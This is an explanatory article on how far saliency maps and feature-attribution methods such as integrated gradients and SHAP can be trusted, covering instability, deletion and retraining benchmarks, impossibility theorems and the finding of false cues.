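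With many input features, w·δ can be large even if each feature changes only slightly. Suppose w has length 1 and all n weights have the same size, 1/√n. If every feature changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ is ε√n, which is about 388ε for a photograph with 150,528 features and 55ε for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel, and w·δ is typically only about ε. This fits the findings that calculated changes had more effect than random ones and that maps of CIFAR-10 pictures were more stable than maps of ImageNet photographs.

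In the simple model, all gradient entries change by the same proportion, so the map gets brighter or darker but keeps its pattern. The pattern can change only if a network has several units that respond differently to δ. In deep networks, the input changes that affect the map most can also differ greatly from those that affect the score most. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between these two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and describe them as roughly perpendicular, which explains how a map can change so much while the prediction stays steady.

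Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude that the methods are broken. The gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered photograph, but that sensitivity changes quickly between them. The distinction matters little to someone reading the map. If a bright patch on the zebra's flank moves when invisible noise is added, the reader learns about one exact list of pixel values and not much about photographs of this zebra.

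### Training networks for steadier maps

If the network causes the instability, changing the network may reduce it. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, start from the same one-unit model and derive a limit on how far the gradient can move when the input changes from x to z:

‖∇S(z) − ∇S(x)‖ ≤ max|g″| × ‖w‖² × ‖z − x‖

The gradient is steadier when the function is less curved and the weights are smaller. The limit for integrated gradients also depends on the slope of g and grows with the distance between the input and the baseline.

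Bhusal and colleagues then looked for a way to train flatter networks. *Adversarial training* searches for the small change to each training picture that most raises the network's error, then trains the network on the changed picture. This makes predictions steadier, and they expected it to make maps steadier too. They combined it with *feature-map smoothing*, which blurs the grids of values that an early layer outputs, mixes the blurred grids and adds the result to the originals.

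When random noise was added to pictures without changing the prediction, the maps from ordinary networks changed fastest, so the problem that Ghorbani and colleagues described in 2017 persists. Adversarial training made the maps more stable by this measure, and smoothing stabilized them further. Adversarial training also concentrated the attributions on fewer pixels.

The results were less favourable on a second measure, relative output stability (ROS), which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's raw scores. Lower values are better. ImageNette is a set of ten easy ImageNet classes.

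| Data | Training | Accuracy | ROS, gradient | ROS, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Ordinary | 89.9% | 11.03 | 7.26 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 13.12 | 9.19 |
| | Adversarial with smoothing | 80.3% | 11.77 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 2.33 | 4.25 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 2.55 | 4.48 |
| | Adversarial with smoothing | 80.8% | 2.54 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 2.74 | 5.56 |
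| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 2.88 | 5.60 |
| | Adversarial with smoothing | 66.6% | 2.77 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training made ROS worse in every case. Smoothing reversed part of that effect, but ordinary training still had the best value throughout. (For IG on CIFAR-10 with smoothing, a later table in the same paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36, and 4.16 would be better than ordinary training.) The kind of blur also mattered. On ImageNette, replacing each value with the mean of its neighbourhood lowered ROS to 2.52 for the gradient and 5.03 for IG, both better than ordinary training. On the clothing pictures, the same filter gave IG a ROS of 10.18, worse than adversarial training alone. Bhusal and colleagues also report that 65 graduate students rated the smoothed networks' gradient maps highest for sufficiency and trust, though for trust the lead over adversarial training alone was small.

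The method greatly reduces accuracy, by about 10 percentage points on two of the data sets and almost 30 on ImageNette. The experiments covered only convolutional networks and fairly small sets of pictures, so it isn't known whether the method works for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Because the method requires training a new network, it can't steady the maps of one already in use. If a hospital retrained its X-ray classifier this way, it would get steadier maps of the new classifier but would still have to explain the old one's decisions.

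## Testing whether the highlighted features affect the output

### Deletion and insertion

A map can depend on the trained weights and stay steady under noise but highlight pixels that hardly affect the score. Changing those pixels and running the network again tests their effect directly.

A *deletion test* on the zebra photograph ranks the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest. A program replaces the top few per cent with an uninformative value, such as the average colour, runs the network and records the zebra probability. It repeats this with the next few per cent until nothing of the photograph remains. With a good map, the probability falls early. An *insertion test* starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so with a good map the probability rises early. The area under each curve gives a single number. Suppose two maps of the zebra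 produce these probabilities:

| Share of pixels changed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

Map A does better on the deletion test because its deletion area is smaller. The DiffID scores in the comparison of baselines and paths combine the insertion and deletion tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.35 for map A.

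Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the probability may also fall because the damaged picture is unfamiliar to the network. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a trained network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the pictures, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen pictures like them.

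### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues based their benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), on this observation. They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the pixels with the highest attributions with the average colour, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the modified images. A larger drop in the new network's accuracy indicates a better map. They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. Testing 18 ways of making a map on three collections of photographs (ImageNet, Food 101 and Birdsnap) required 540 modified data sets.

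The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and IG with a black baseline all did worse than removing pixels at random, on every dataset and at every percentage of pixels removed, with the widest gap at 90%. They also did no better than an edge detector. Ordinary SmoothGrad, with 15 noisy copies, did worse than random removal too, and when applied to the gradient or IG, it did worse than a single map from the same method.

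Two other ways of averaging did far better than random removal. If gₖ is the attribution from noisy copy k, *SmoothGrad-Squared* averages gₖ² and *VarGrad* takes the variance of the gₖ. The average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average, so the two methods give nearly the same result when positive and negative values cancel, which Hooker and colleagues found in many images.

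Squaring without any averaging also lifted the three basic methods slightly above random removal. Squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, so the gain probably comes from pixels with large negative attributions, which a signed ranking puts last. The worse-than-random result is therefore less serious, at least for people who look at absolute values, but slightly better than random is still poor for methods meant to find important pixels. IG also did poorly in a later CIFAR-10 experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), where the retrained network kept its original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone.

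### What retraining measures

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that a retrained network is a different network, but argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that the retraining test indicates how well a method finds the key features of the data set, whereas deletion measures one particular model.

An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues used to defend retraining illustrates the difference. They generated data with 16 features by the formula

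x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

Only four of the dataset's 16 features carry information about the label. Removing the other 12 first tests the worst possible ranking, one that treats the uninformative features as the most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until the first informative feature was removed.

Hooker and colleagues treat the early fall as an error of the deletion test. But all 16 features share the noise η, so a fitted linear model will generally give some weight to the 12 uninformative features to subtract that noise from the four informative ones. Deleting the 12 removes this correction. The original model did use them, and the retrained model does not need them because it can cancel the noise within the four informative features.

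Redundant features cause a similar problem. If a photograph contains two copies of the same clue, removing one doesn't change accuracy, even if the original network used only that one. Hooker and colleagues therefore test removing several percentages of the pixels, and expect accuracy to drop sharply once the last copy is gone.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map is so precise that removing the highlighted pixels leaves a grey patch in the exact shape of a zebra, the retrained network can learn to recognise the patch, so its accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of missing pixels are extra cues, and a later variant called ROAD changes the removal procedure to reduce these cues.

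Neither version removes a bias towards blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in a version revised for a 2026 workshop, compare two ways of removing pixels that ignore the model entirely. One removes scattered random pixels and the other a single random rectangle of the same area. These are the accuracies after retraining on photographs of 200 bird species:

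| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.56% | 72.69% | 70.99% | 67.72% | 61.95% |
| One rectangle | 65.86% | 43.84% | 28.15% | 17.05% | 5.33% |

Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a missing block. A map with scattered bright dots is therefore at a disadvantage in this test, however faithful it is. Song and colleagues blurred the maps from several methods. Blurring uses only the finished map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with ROAD. Blurring Grad-CAM's maps, which are already coarse, gave no clear result. Before any blurring, the smoothness of the removed areas alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods.

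They also prove that a map's score can improve even when the map no longer depends on the model. The proof uses two random bits, the first of which is the label. If a map marks the second bit, removing that bit leaves the label readable, so the map scores badly. If every map is replaced with a fixed one that marks the first bit, the retrained network can only guess, which gives the best possible score.

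This makes the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad look less certain. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed more scattered pixels, so some of the two methods' lead may come only from the shape of the regions they remove. The same doubt applies to the retraining result for the spectral path, unless its maps are no smoother than those of the methods it was compared with.

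### Networks with a known answer

All these tests leave us guessing what the network uses, but someone who builds a network by hand knows. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set all the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand. These networks process a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and each detects one *motif*, a particular arrangement of atoms. The team checked each network on more than five million molecules without its motif, as well as on molecules with it, and found no errors. The networks were never trained, so if a map highlights atoms outside the motif, the reason cannot be a learned shortcut.

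Each map's score is its AUROC, the chance that a random atom in the motif gets a higher attribution than a random atom outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Each network came in two versions, one whose output can grow without limit and one whose output stops at 1. The scores below are averages over the 14 motifs.

| Method | Unlimited output | Output capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|
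| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| IG | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley values, estimated by sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |

The plain gradient fails completely on the capped networks because their output is saturated at 1 for any molecule with the motif. Integrated gradients loses points on the uncapped networks because their output is the maximum over all atoms, so if a molecule contains the motif twice, the gradient reaches only one copy.

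IG ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule for 11 of the 14 capped networks. Its clearest failure was on a motif that contains a nitrogen atom, where about 15% of the rankings were wrong. In one molecule, a carbon outside the motif got a higher attribution than two atoms inside it.

Matuszek and colleagues traced this error through the weights. One unit detects whether the nitrogen has at least four carbon neighbours. Each neighbour contributes the product of three values, one each for the carbon, the nitrogen and the bond between them. IG starts from a baseline of zeros, so at position α on the line all three values are α, and the unit outputs ReLU(4α³ − 3), which becomes positive at about α = 0.91. Beyond that point, raising the value of any of the four carbons, including the one outside the motif, raises the unit's output. The increase passes through the later layers to the final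 score, and the gradient for the carbon outside the motif peaks near α = 0.98.

Yet removing that carbon altogether leaves the output at 1, because the network has a separate route for nitrogens with three carbon neighbours. The output drops to 0 only with a fractional carbon, which is enough to shut off the route for three neighbours but not to open the route for four.

For another motif, the atom at fault doesn't change the capped output at any strength while the rest of the molecule is intact. A function with two inputs shows how it can still get credit:

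F(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁(1 + x₂))

If both inputs can only be 0 or 1, F always equals x₁ and x₂ is irrelevant. But on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), F is α + α² at the point (α, α) until it reaches 1 at α = 0.618. Up to there, the gradient for x₂ is α, so integrated gradients attributes 0.19 to x₂ and 0.81 to x₁. This doesn't violate sensitivity(b), the axiom that irrelevant features get zero attribution, because x₂ does affect F at fractional values. For molecules, the straight path likewise passes through inputs with fractional atoms, which no real molecule has.

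Matuszek and colleagues then made the error worse on purpose. For one simple motif, they built a second network that passes its intermediate results through several extra layers, using neighbouring atoms as relays. Both networks gave correct answers on a million test molecules, but IG ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule with the original network and in only 7.6% with the second. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because the two networks agree on real molecules but differ on the fractional ones in between.

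In a more conventional network, which tests for fluorine together with a carbon–oxygen double bond, IG scored only 0.708 and the plain gradient 0.788. The network represents oxygen as a list of zeros, the same as the baseline, so IG assigns oxygen zero attribution even though the network requires it.

These results can't be used to estimate how often IG goes wrong in trained networks, and Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to rank methods. But they designed the networks so that setting an atom's values to zero has exactly the same effect as removing it, which means deletion avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs here. They prove that removing all the motif atoms lowers the capped output from 1 to 0, while keeping only those atoms leaves it at 1.

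### Overlap with an outline

For photographs and X-rays, researchers often use an easier substitute for a known answer. They have people outline the object or the diseased area, then measure how much of the map falls inside the outline. Simonyan and colleagues' contest entry, described earlier, was an early example. One common score, *relevance rank accuracy*, is the share of the K pixels with the highest attributions that fall inside the outline, where K is the number of pixels the outline contains.

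In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested whether larger networks get better scores. They compared 11 models, with 7 million to 303 million weights, on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, photographs of pets, and X-rays of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax). They made 90 comparisons, each between models of different sizes from the same family. The largest model scored highest in 11, a smaller one matched or beat it in 31, and the differences in the other 48 were not statistically significant.

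The scores themselves are more striking than the effect of size. A random ranking puts about as large a share of its top pixels inside the outline as the outline covers of the image, which makes it a useful comparison:

| Images | Share of image inside the outline | Plain gradient | IG | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.247–0.296 | 0.201–0.235 | 0.195–0.349 |
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.320–0.367 | 0.328–0.358 | 0.313–0.458 |
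| Pneumothorax | 0.014 | 0.014–0.033 | 0.018–0.032 | 0.009–0.024 |

The ranges cover all 11 models. IG scores only slightly above chance on the pets, even though nearly all the models classify them almost perfectly. On the pneumothorax images, the models' diagnoses reached an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.77 to 0.87, but the maps barely overlapped the outlines. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that these models may rely on something outside the diseased area, but also note that the outlines are so small that a slight misplacement sharply lowers the score.

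When a saliency map is scored by how closely it matches the object in the image, a low score may be due to the map or to the network. If a network recognises zebras by the savannah around them, a faithful map highlights the savannah and scores worse than a map that traces the animal.

A high overlap score is also weak evidence, since an edge detector or an untrained network can produce one. Even if the network uses the pixels inside the outline, it may respond to the legs or the shape of the head rather than the stripes. Overlap is useful for judging a map only when there is independent evidence that the network relies on the outlined area, as there is for the hand-built networks.

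### When methods disagree

Different methods often rank the same features differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For example, if one method ranks four words A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, C, A, D, their rank correlation is 0.4. The first method ranks A as the most important word, while the second ranks it third.

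Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two maps is correct, since each method has its own axioms and assumptions. This holds when the methods measure different things, as the gradient and IG do at a saturated input. But the question of which atoms a hand-built network needs has a correct answer, and some maps get it wrong. Two maps that agree can also both be wrong, because methods that share a baseline can miss the same features.

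The best test therefore depends on what the user wants to know. Someone with one trained network and one photograph should use deletion on that network, because retraining would replace the network they want to explain. They can reduce the unfamiliarity problem by repeating the test with several replacements, such as a blur and the average colour, and by comparing the result with a control. Scattered random pixels are too easy a control for a map with large bright areas. A fairer control is to cover an area of the same size and shape elsewhere in the photograph and check that the score falls less.

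Retraining is a good way to find out which parts of the images carry information about the label. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the accuracy. A hand-built network is a good first test for a new attribution method because the developer can trace an error to particular weights. The method still needs testing on the kind of trained networks people will use it on.

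## Predicting what a change in one input feature will do

### Shares and effects

A map can pass all of these tests and still mislead someone who uses it to predict what a change will do. For F = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), IG attributes 3 of the output of 6 to each feature. But setting either feature to 0 removes all 6. These two effects add up to 12, while IG's attributions must add up to 6, so the attributions can't equal the effects.

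In a model that adds up separate functions of single features, F(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), IG gives feature i the share fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ). This is exactly how much the output falls if someone resets that feature to its baseline value. But the share doesn't determine how the output changes if someone halves the feature or raises it a little.

*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), which deals with people who change their own features to get a better score, gives an example. The model is x₁ − x₂², and the person has x₂ = 4. Shapley values here compare the person with the average of the data, so the Shapley value of x₂ is the average of x₂² minus 16. If the values of x₂ in the data are spread evenly from 2 to 5, that average is 13 and the Shapley value is −3. If they are spread evenly from 2 to 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. In both cases the model's slope for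 x₂ at this point is −8, so someone who raises x₂ because its Shapley value is +12 will get a lower score.

When features interact, the shares can even go to the wrong feature. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, studied SHAP, a widely used method that computes Shapley values relative to the model's average output. With its one free setting at 1, their first example is this function:

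| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), changing x₂ alone does not affect the output, while changing x₁ alone raises it from 1 to 3. Yet SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. The average output is 0. It becomes 1 if we fix x₁ at its actual value, 2 if we fix x₂, and 1 if we fix both. x₁ therefore adds 1 if we fix it first and subtracts 1 if we fix it second, which averages to 0. x₂ adds 2 if we fix it first and 0 if we fix it second, which averages to 1.

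IG also fails to predict the effect of changing x₁ in this function. The formula −5 + 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 8x₁x₂ gives the same four outputs and has a gradient everywhere. For the input (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), IG attributes +2 to x₁, but setting x₁ to 0 raises the output by 2.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for many questions, no way of reading the map can avoid the problems in these examples.

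Take a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether a small increase in feature i raises the score. Someone sees only the attributions A and answers by a rule h, where h(A) is the probability of answering yes. The rule might be to say yes whenever feature i has a positive attribution, or something much more elaborate. Two numbers measure how good it is, as with a medical test. *Sensitivity* is the probability of a yes when yes is correct, and *specificity* is the probability of a no when no is correct, each for the model on which the rule does worst. (This sensitivity has nothing to do with the axioms of that name.) The theorem states that for any complete and linear attribution method and any rule h,

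specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the map and says yes with probability p already reaches this limit, with a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. A rule guaranteed to catch at least 90% of the true cases will, in the worst case, wrongly say yes to at least 90% of the false ones.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the possible models must include functions that behave one way near the input and another way further off. Bilodeau and colleagues call this a moderately rich class, and neural networks easily meet the requirement. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the area the question is about. If the baseline were right next to the input, the feature's share would be the effect of a small change.

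One input feature is enough to see how the proof works. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and ask whether a small increase in x raises the output:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| min(x, 1 − x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a single feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The first two functions therefore both have attribution 1, though a small increase in x raises one and lowers the other. Any rule based on the attribution must give the answer "yes" with the same probability q for both. The correct answer is "yes" for the first function and "no" for the second, so the sensitivity is at most q and the specificity is at most 1 − q. Their sum is therefore at most 1, which proves the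 theorem.

The last two rows do the same for whether the model responds to the feature at all. Both functions get an attribution of 0, but min(x, 1 − x) falls as soon as x rises above 1. This is consistent with the sensitivity(b) axiom, which allows relevant features to get an attribution of 0.

These are all ordinary functions. For inputs of zero or more, for example, the second is 3 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5), a network with two hidden units.

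The argument extends to more features if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, because each feature then gets the same attribution as it would from its own function alone. (The linearity axiom given earlier doesn't quite guarantee this, but it holds for IG and for Shapley values with a fixed baseline.) We can therefore choose each feature's function separately. For the zebra photograph, two networks could have exactly the same IG map but respond in opposite ways to a slight increase in any one of the 150,528 pixel values.

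Choosing a different baseline only changes which functions receive the same attributions. Combining maps from several baselines doesn't solve the problem either if all the baselines lie some distance from the input. With one feature, each extra baseline fixes the function's output at one more point, but the function can still change direction between the nearest baseline and the input.

The theorem is about what a person can infer from an attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. A method can satisfy both, as IG does. Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable. Their description is closer to a separate proof in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable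 and complete.

### How often the sign is wrong

Because a worst case might be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also drew functions at random from a simple family, with a baseline that averages zero. They proved that the attribution points in the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

It is easy to see where a number like that comes from. Divide the line from the baseline to the input into k equal pieces and draw the slope of each piece independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. IG averages all k slopes, while the effect of a small change depends only on the last one. The probability that the two have different signs is

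arccos(1/√k) / π

This probability is 25% for two pieces, 33% for four, 40% for ten and 47% for a hundred. The more often the function changes direction along the path, the closer the sign of the attribution comes to being random. Neighbouring pieces of a real network's score usually have related slopes, so these figures are probably too pessimistic for trained networks, but only experiments can show by how much.

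### The gradient does better for very small changes

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it does answer questions about sufficiently small changes. If the slope g at the input changes by at most β per unit of distance, then raising the feature by δ changes the score by an amount between

gδ − βδ²/2 and gδ + βδ²/2

The sign of the gradient is therefore right whenever δ is smaller than 2|g|/β. With a slope of 0.5 and β = 10, that means changes smaller than 0.1. But a person who has only the map doesn't know β. In a ReLU network the slope can jump, so there may be no finite β, and the gradient is reliable only until the input crosses the edge of its current linear region.

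For larger changes, the attribution may do better than the gradient. The second function in the table above has a slope of −1 at x = 1, so a straight-line prediction from the gradient is that lowering x to 0 will raise the output by 1. The output actually falls by 1, which matches the attribution. Lowering x only to 0.9 raises the output by 0.1, which matches the gradient but not the attribution.

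### Results on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, some of tables and some of images, and measured how well attributions could be used to answer questions in two practical tasks. The uses they discuss include finding false cues and *recourse*, which means telling people what they could change to get a better decision. IG performed close to random guessing in almost all comparisons. Methods that use only the area around the input sometimes did better on tables but not on images.

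These networks were trained in the ordinary way, and IG still gave the experimenters little information. This result matters more than the theorem for anyone who hopes that trained networks are better behaved than the functions in the proof. The poor performance of local methods on images is also consistent with the unstable gradients that Smilkov and colleagues and Ghorbani and colleagues found in image networks.

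More recent evidence from language models is indirect. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares attribution scores for a module added to two language models with the measured effects of removing parts of that module. For the attribution method RelP, the median rank correlation was 0.18 in one model and 0.16 in the other, weaker than for IG. These correlations are somewhat better than guessing but far too weak to rely on for a single prediction.

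### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead deciding exactly what the question is and then running the model on changed inputs. Many people who use explanations skip the first step. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model go through 617 papers on explainability from 2023 and 2024, and found that only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 70.6% used feature attribution, the most popular kind of method, and 44.1% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Most still found explanations at least moderately helpful, though the survey can't show whether their conclusions were right.

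Once someone has specified a change to the input, measuring its effect often takes little computation. Finding out what happens to x₁x₂ when x₁ becomes 0 takes one extra run, as does covering the zebra's flank with a grey square. An IG map with 300 steps takes about as much computation as 600 runs of the network. That is enough runs to test three different changes to each of the 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide. These tests also don't require access to the network's weights.

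The objection to deletion tests is that damaged pictures are unlike those the network was trained on. This objection is weaker when the goal is to find the network's output for a changed picture, because running the network on that picture gives the exact output.

Querying the model takes many evaluations when the question covers a whole neighbourhood in which many features vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the number of evaluations, which grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features, 20,000 evaluations give a sensitivity of about 88%, and 22,000 give 90%. The figures are the same if the behaviour in question occurs only in a region that covers 40% of each feature's range. A random point then falls in that region with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, so 22,000 random points have a 90% chance of hitting it at least once. With twenty features,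 the same chance would take about 210 million points. Covering all the pixels of a photograph this way is infeasible, so the person has to narrow the question to a few changes that matter.

Even when only one feature changes, testing a few values does not determine the output between them. If someone tests x = 0.8 and x = 1, the output at x = 0.9 could in principle be anything. To narrow the range of possible outputs, they need to know how steep the function can be.

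### When an explanation narrows down the model

One can object that the theorem allows the model to be almost any function. If we knew that the network was nearly linear between the baseline and the input, a feature's share would predict the effects of changing that feature quite well. The dispute is then about how much we know about the network before we look at the map.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turned this into a definition. It starts with the set of all functions that the model could be, given what is already known about it. Learning the model's output for the input x₀ rules out the functions with a different output there. Learning the explanation as well rules out those that would get a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation *informative* if this second step makes the remaining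 set less complex. They use a standard measure of complexity, Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best function in the set can match random labels of +1 and −1 on randomly drawn points.

If the model is known to be linear, the gradient is as informative as possible, because the output and gradient at x₀ together determine the whole function. If the model can be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient isn't informative at all. This is because we can take the function that best matches some set of random labels and bend it in a tiny area around x₀ to give it the required gradient there. Its values at the labelled points stay the same, so it matches the labels just as well as before.

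| Explanation | Not informative if the model can be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function or any polynomial, with bounded outputs; a linear function with tiny wiggles | Linear; a polynomial of limited degree with limited coefficients; a function with limited gradients that change slowly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth; a sum of such trees, each using one feature | A decision tree of limited depth |

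Limiting the size of the gradients isn't enough, because a function can still change direction abruptly. The SHAP result is more surprising, because SHAP uses the model's behaviour over much of the input space. But its scores at x₀ depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A deep enough tree can fit any finite set of points inside regions too small to contain any such inputs, so it can match the labels without changing the scores.

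Günther and colleagues conclude that in audits or legal disputes, such explanations are meaningless unless the developer also vouches for the simplicity of the model or the stability of the explanation. Their definition of "informative" is unusual, however, because any reduction in complexity counts, even a slight one. The right-hand column therefore doesn't guarantee that a person learns anything useful. An uninformative gradient still gives the correct slope at x₀, but a person can't infer anything from it about other inputs.

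They didn't analyse IG, but expect that it might behave differently because its path covers more of the input space. The function f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(10,000x), which stays within 0.001 of the line y = x, shows how this can help. At x = 1 its gradient is about −8.5, but raising x by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.1. IG with a baseline of 0 gives 0.9997, close to the line's slope of 1.

With two features, the protection can disappear. Consider

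F = x₁ + x₂ + 0.001 sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂))

at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). On the straight path, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the path runs along the one direction in which the wiggle is invisible in the output but has its full effect on both gradients. IG gives (11, −9). The shares add up to 2, as they should, yet resetting either feature to 0 lowers the output by about 1. Shapley values with the same baseline are about 1 for each feature, because they use only the outputs at the four corners.

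That isn't a general argument for Shapley values. Létoffé and colleagues prove that misleading SHAP scores also occur for functions with limited steepness and for arbitrarily smooth functions. Smoothness makes the slope at x₀ a good guide over a wider range, but an average over many inputs can still differ from the effect at x₀.

Some researchers have responded to the theorem by dropping one or both axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) presents an attribution method that avoids completeness and linearity because of the theorem. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness overly restrictive, keeps linearity, and builds attributions from very simple functions whose explanation seems clear. A method without these properties falls outside the theorem, but that doesn't by itself make its scores a better guide to what a change will do, so researchers still have to test them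 against measured effects.

Günther and colleagues keep the gradient as the explanation but add a guarantee that it changes only slowly within a stated distance of the input. They prove that this makes the gradient informative for functions with limited gradients. Adversarial training, which Bhusal and colleagues used to get steadier maps, should make such a guarantee easier to give, but it considerably reduces accuracy.

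Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, apply the idea to explanations for the public. One example card, for a loan applicant turned down by a decision tree, includes the advice to save 100 German marks. It also states that the advice holds for larger savings as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a change in job or number of dependants may alter the decision. A second card, for a medical diagnosis, presents several SHAP explanations to show how stable they are, and states whether they match the model's predictions. This works only if the features don't interact strongly. The cards are for tabular data, where each feature, such as savings or blood pressure, already means something to the reader.

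## Finding a false cue with a map

People often make a map to check whether a model relies on a *false cue*, a property that predicts the label in the training data but should not decide it, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. Researchers also call this a spurious feature or a shortcut. The impossibility theorem limits what attributions alone can show about such cues, but maps have helped people find real ones.

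### Cues that people found

PASCAL VOC, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, used pictures from Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and contestants didn't notice the tags for many years, and a classifier learned to recognise horses by them. Explaining the classifier's output for a single test image can be enough to show that it focuses on the tag. Such classifiers are called "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse of around 1900 that supposedly could count. They do well on test pictures from the same source but fail on pictures that lack the false cue.

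Someone who checks maps one at a time can easily miss a rare cue. If 1% of the pictures have a tag, a person who looks at 50 random ones has only about a 40% chance of seeing it. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used a program to group similar maps before a person inspected them, which makes a recurring pattern easier to spot.

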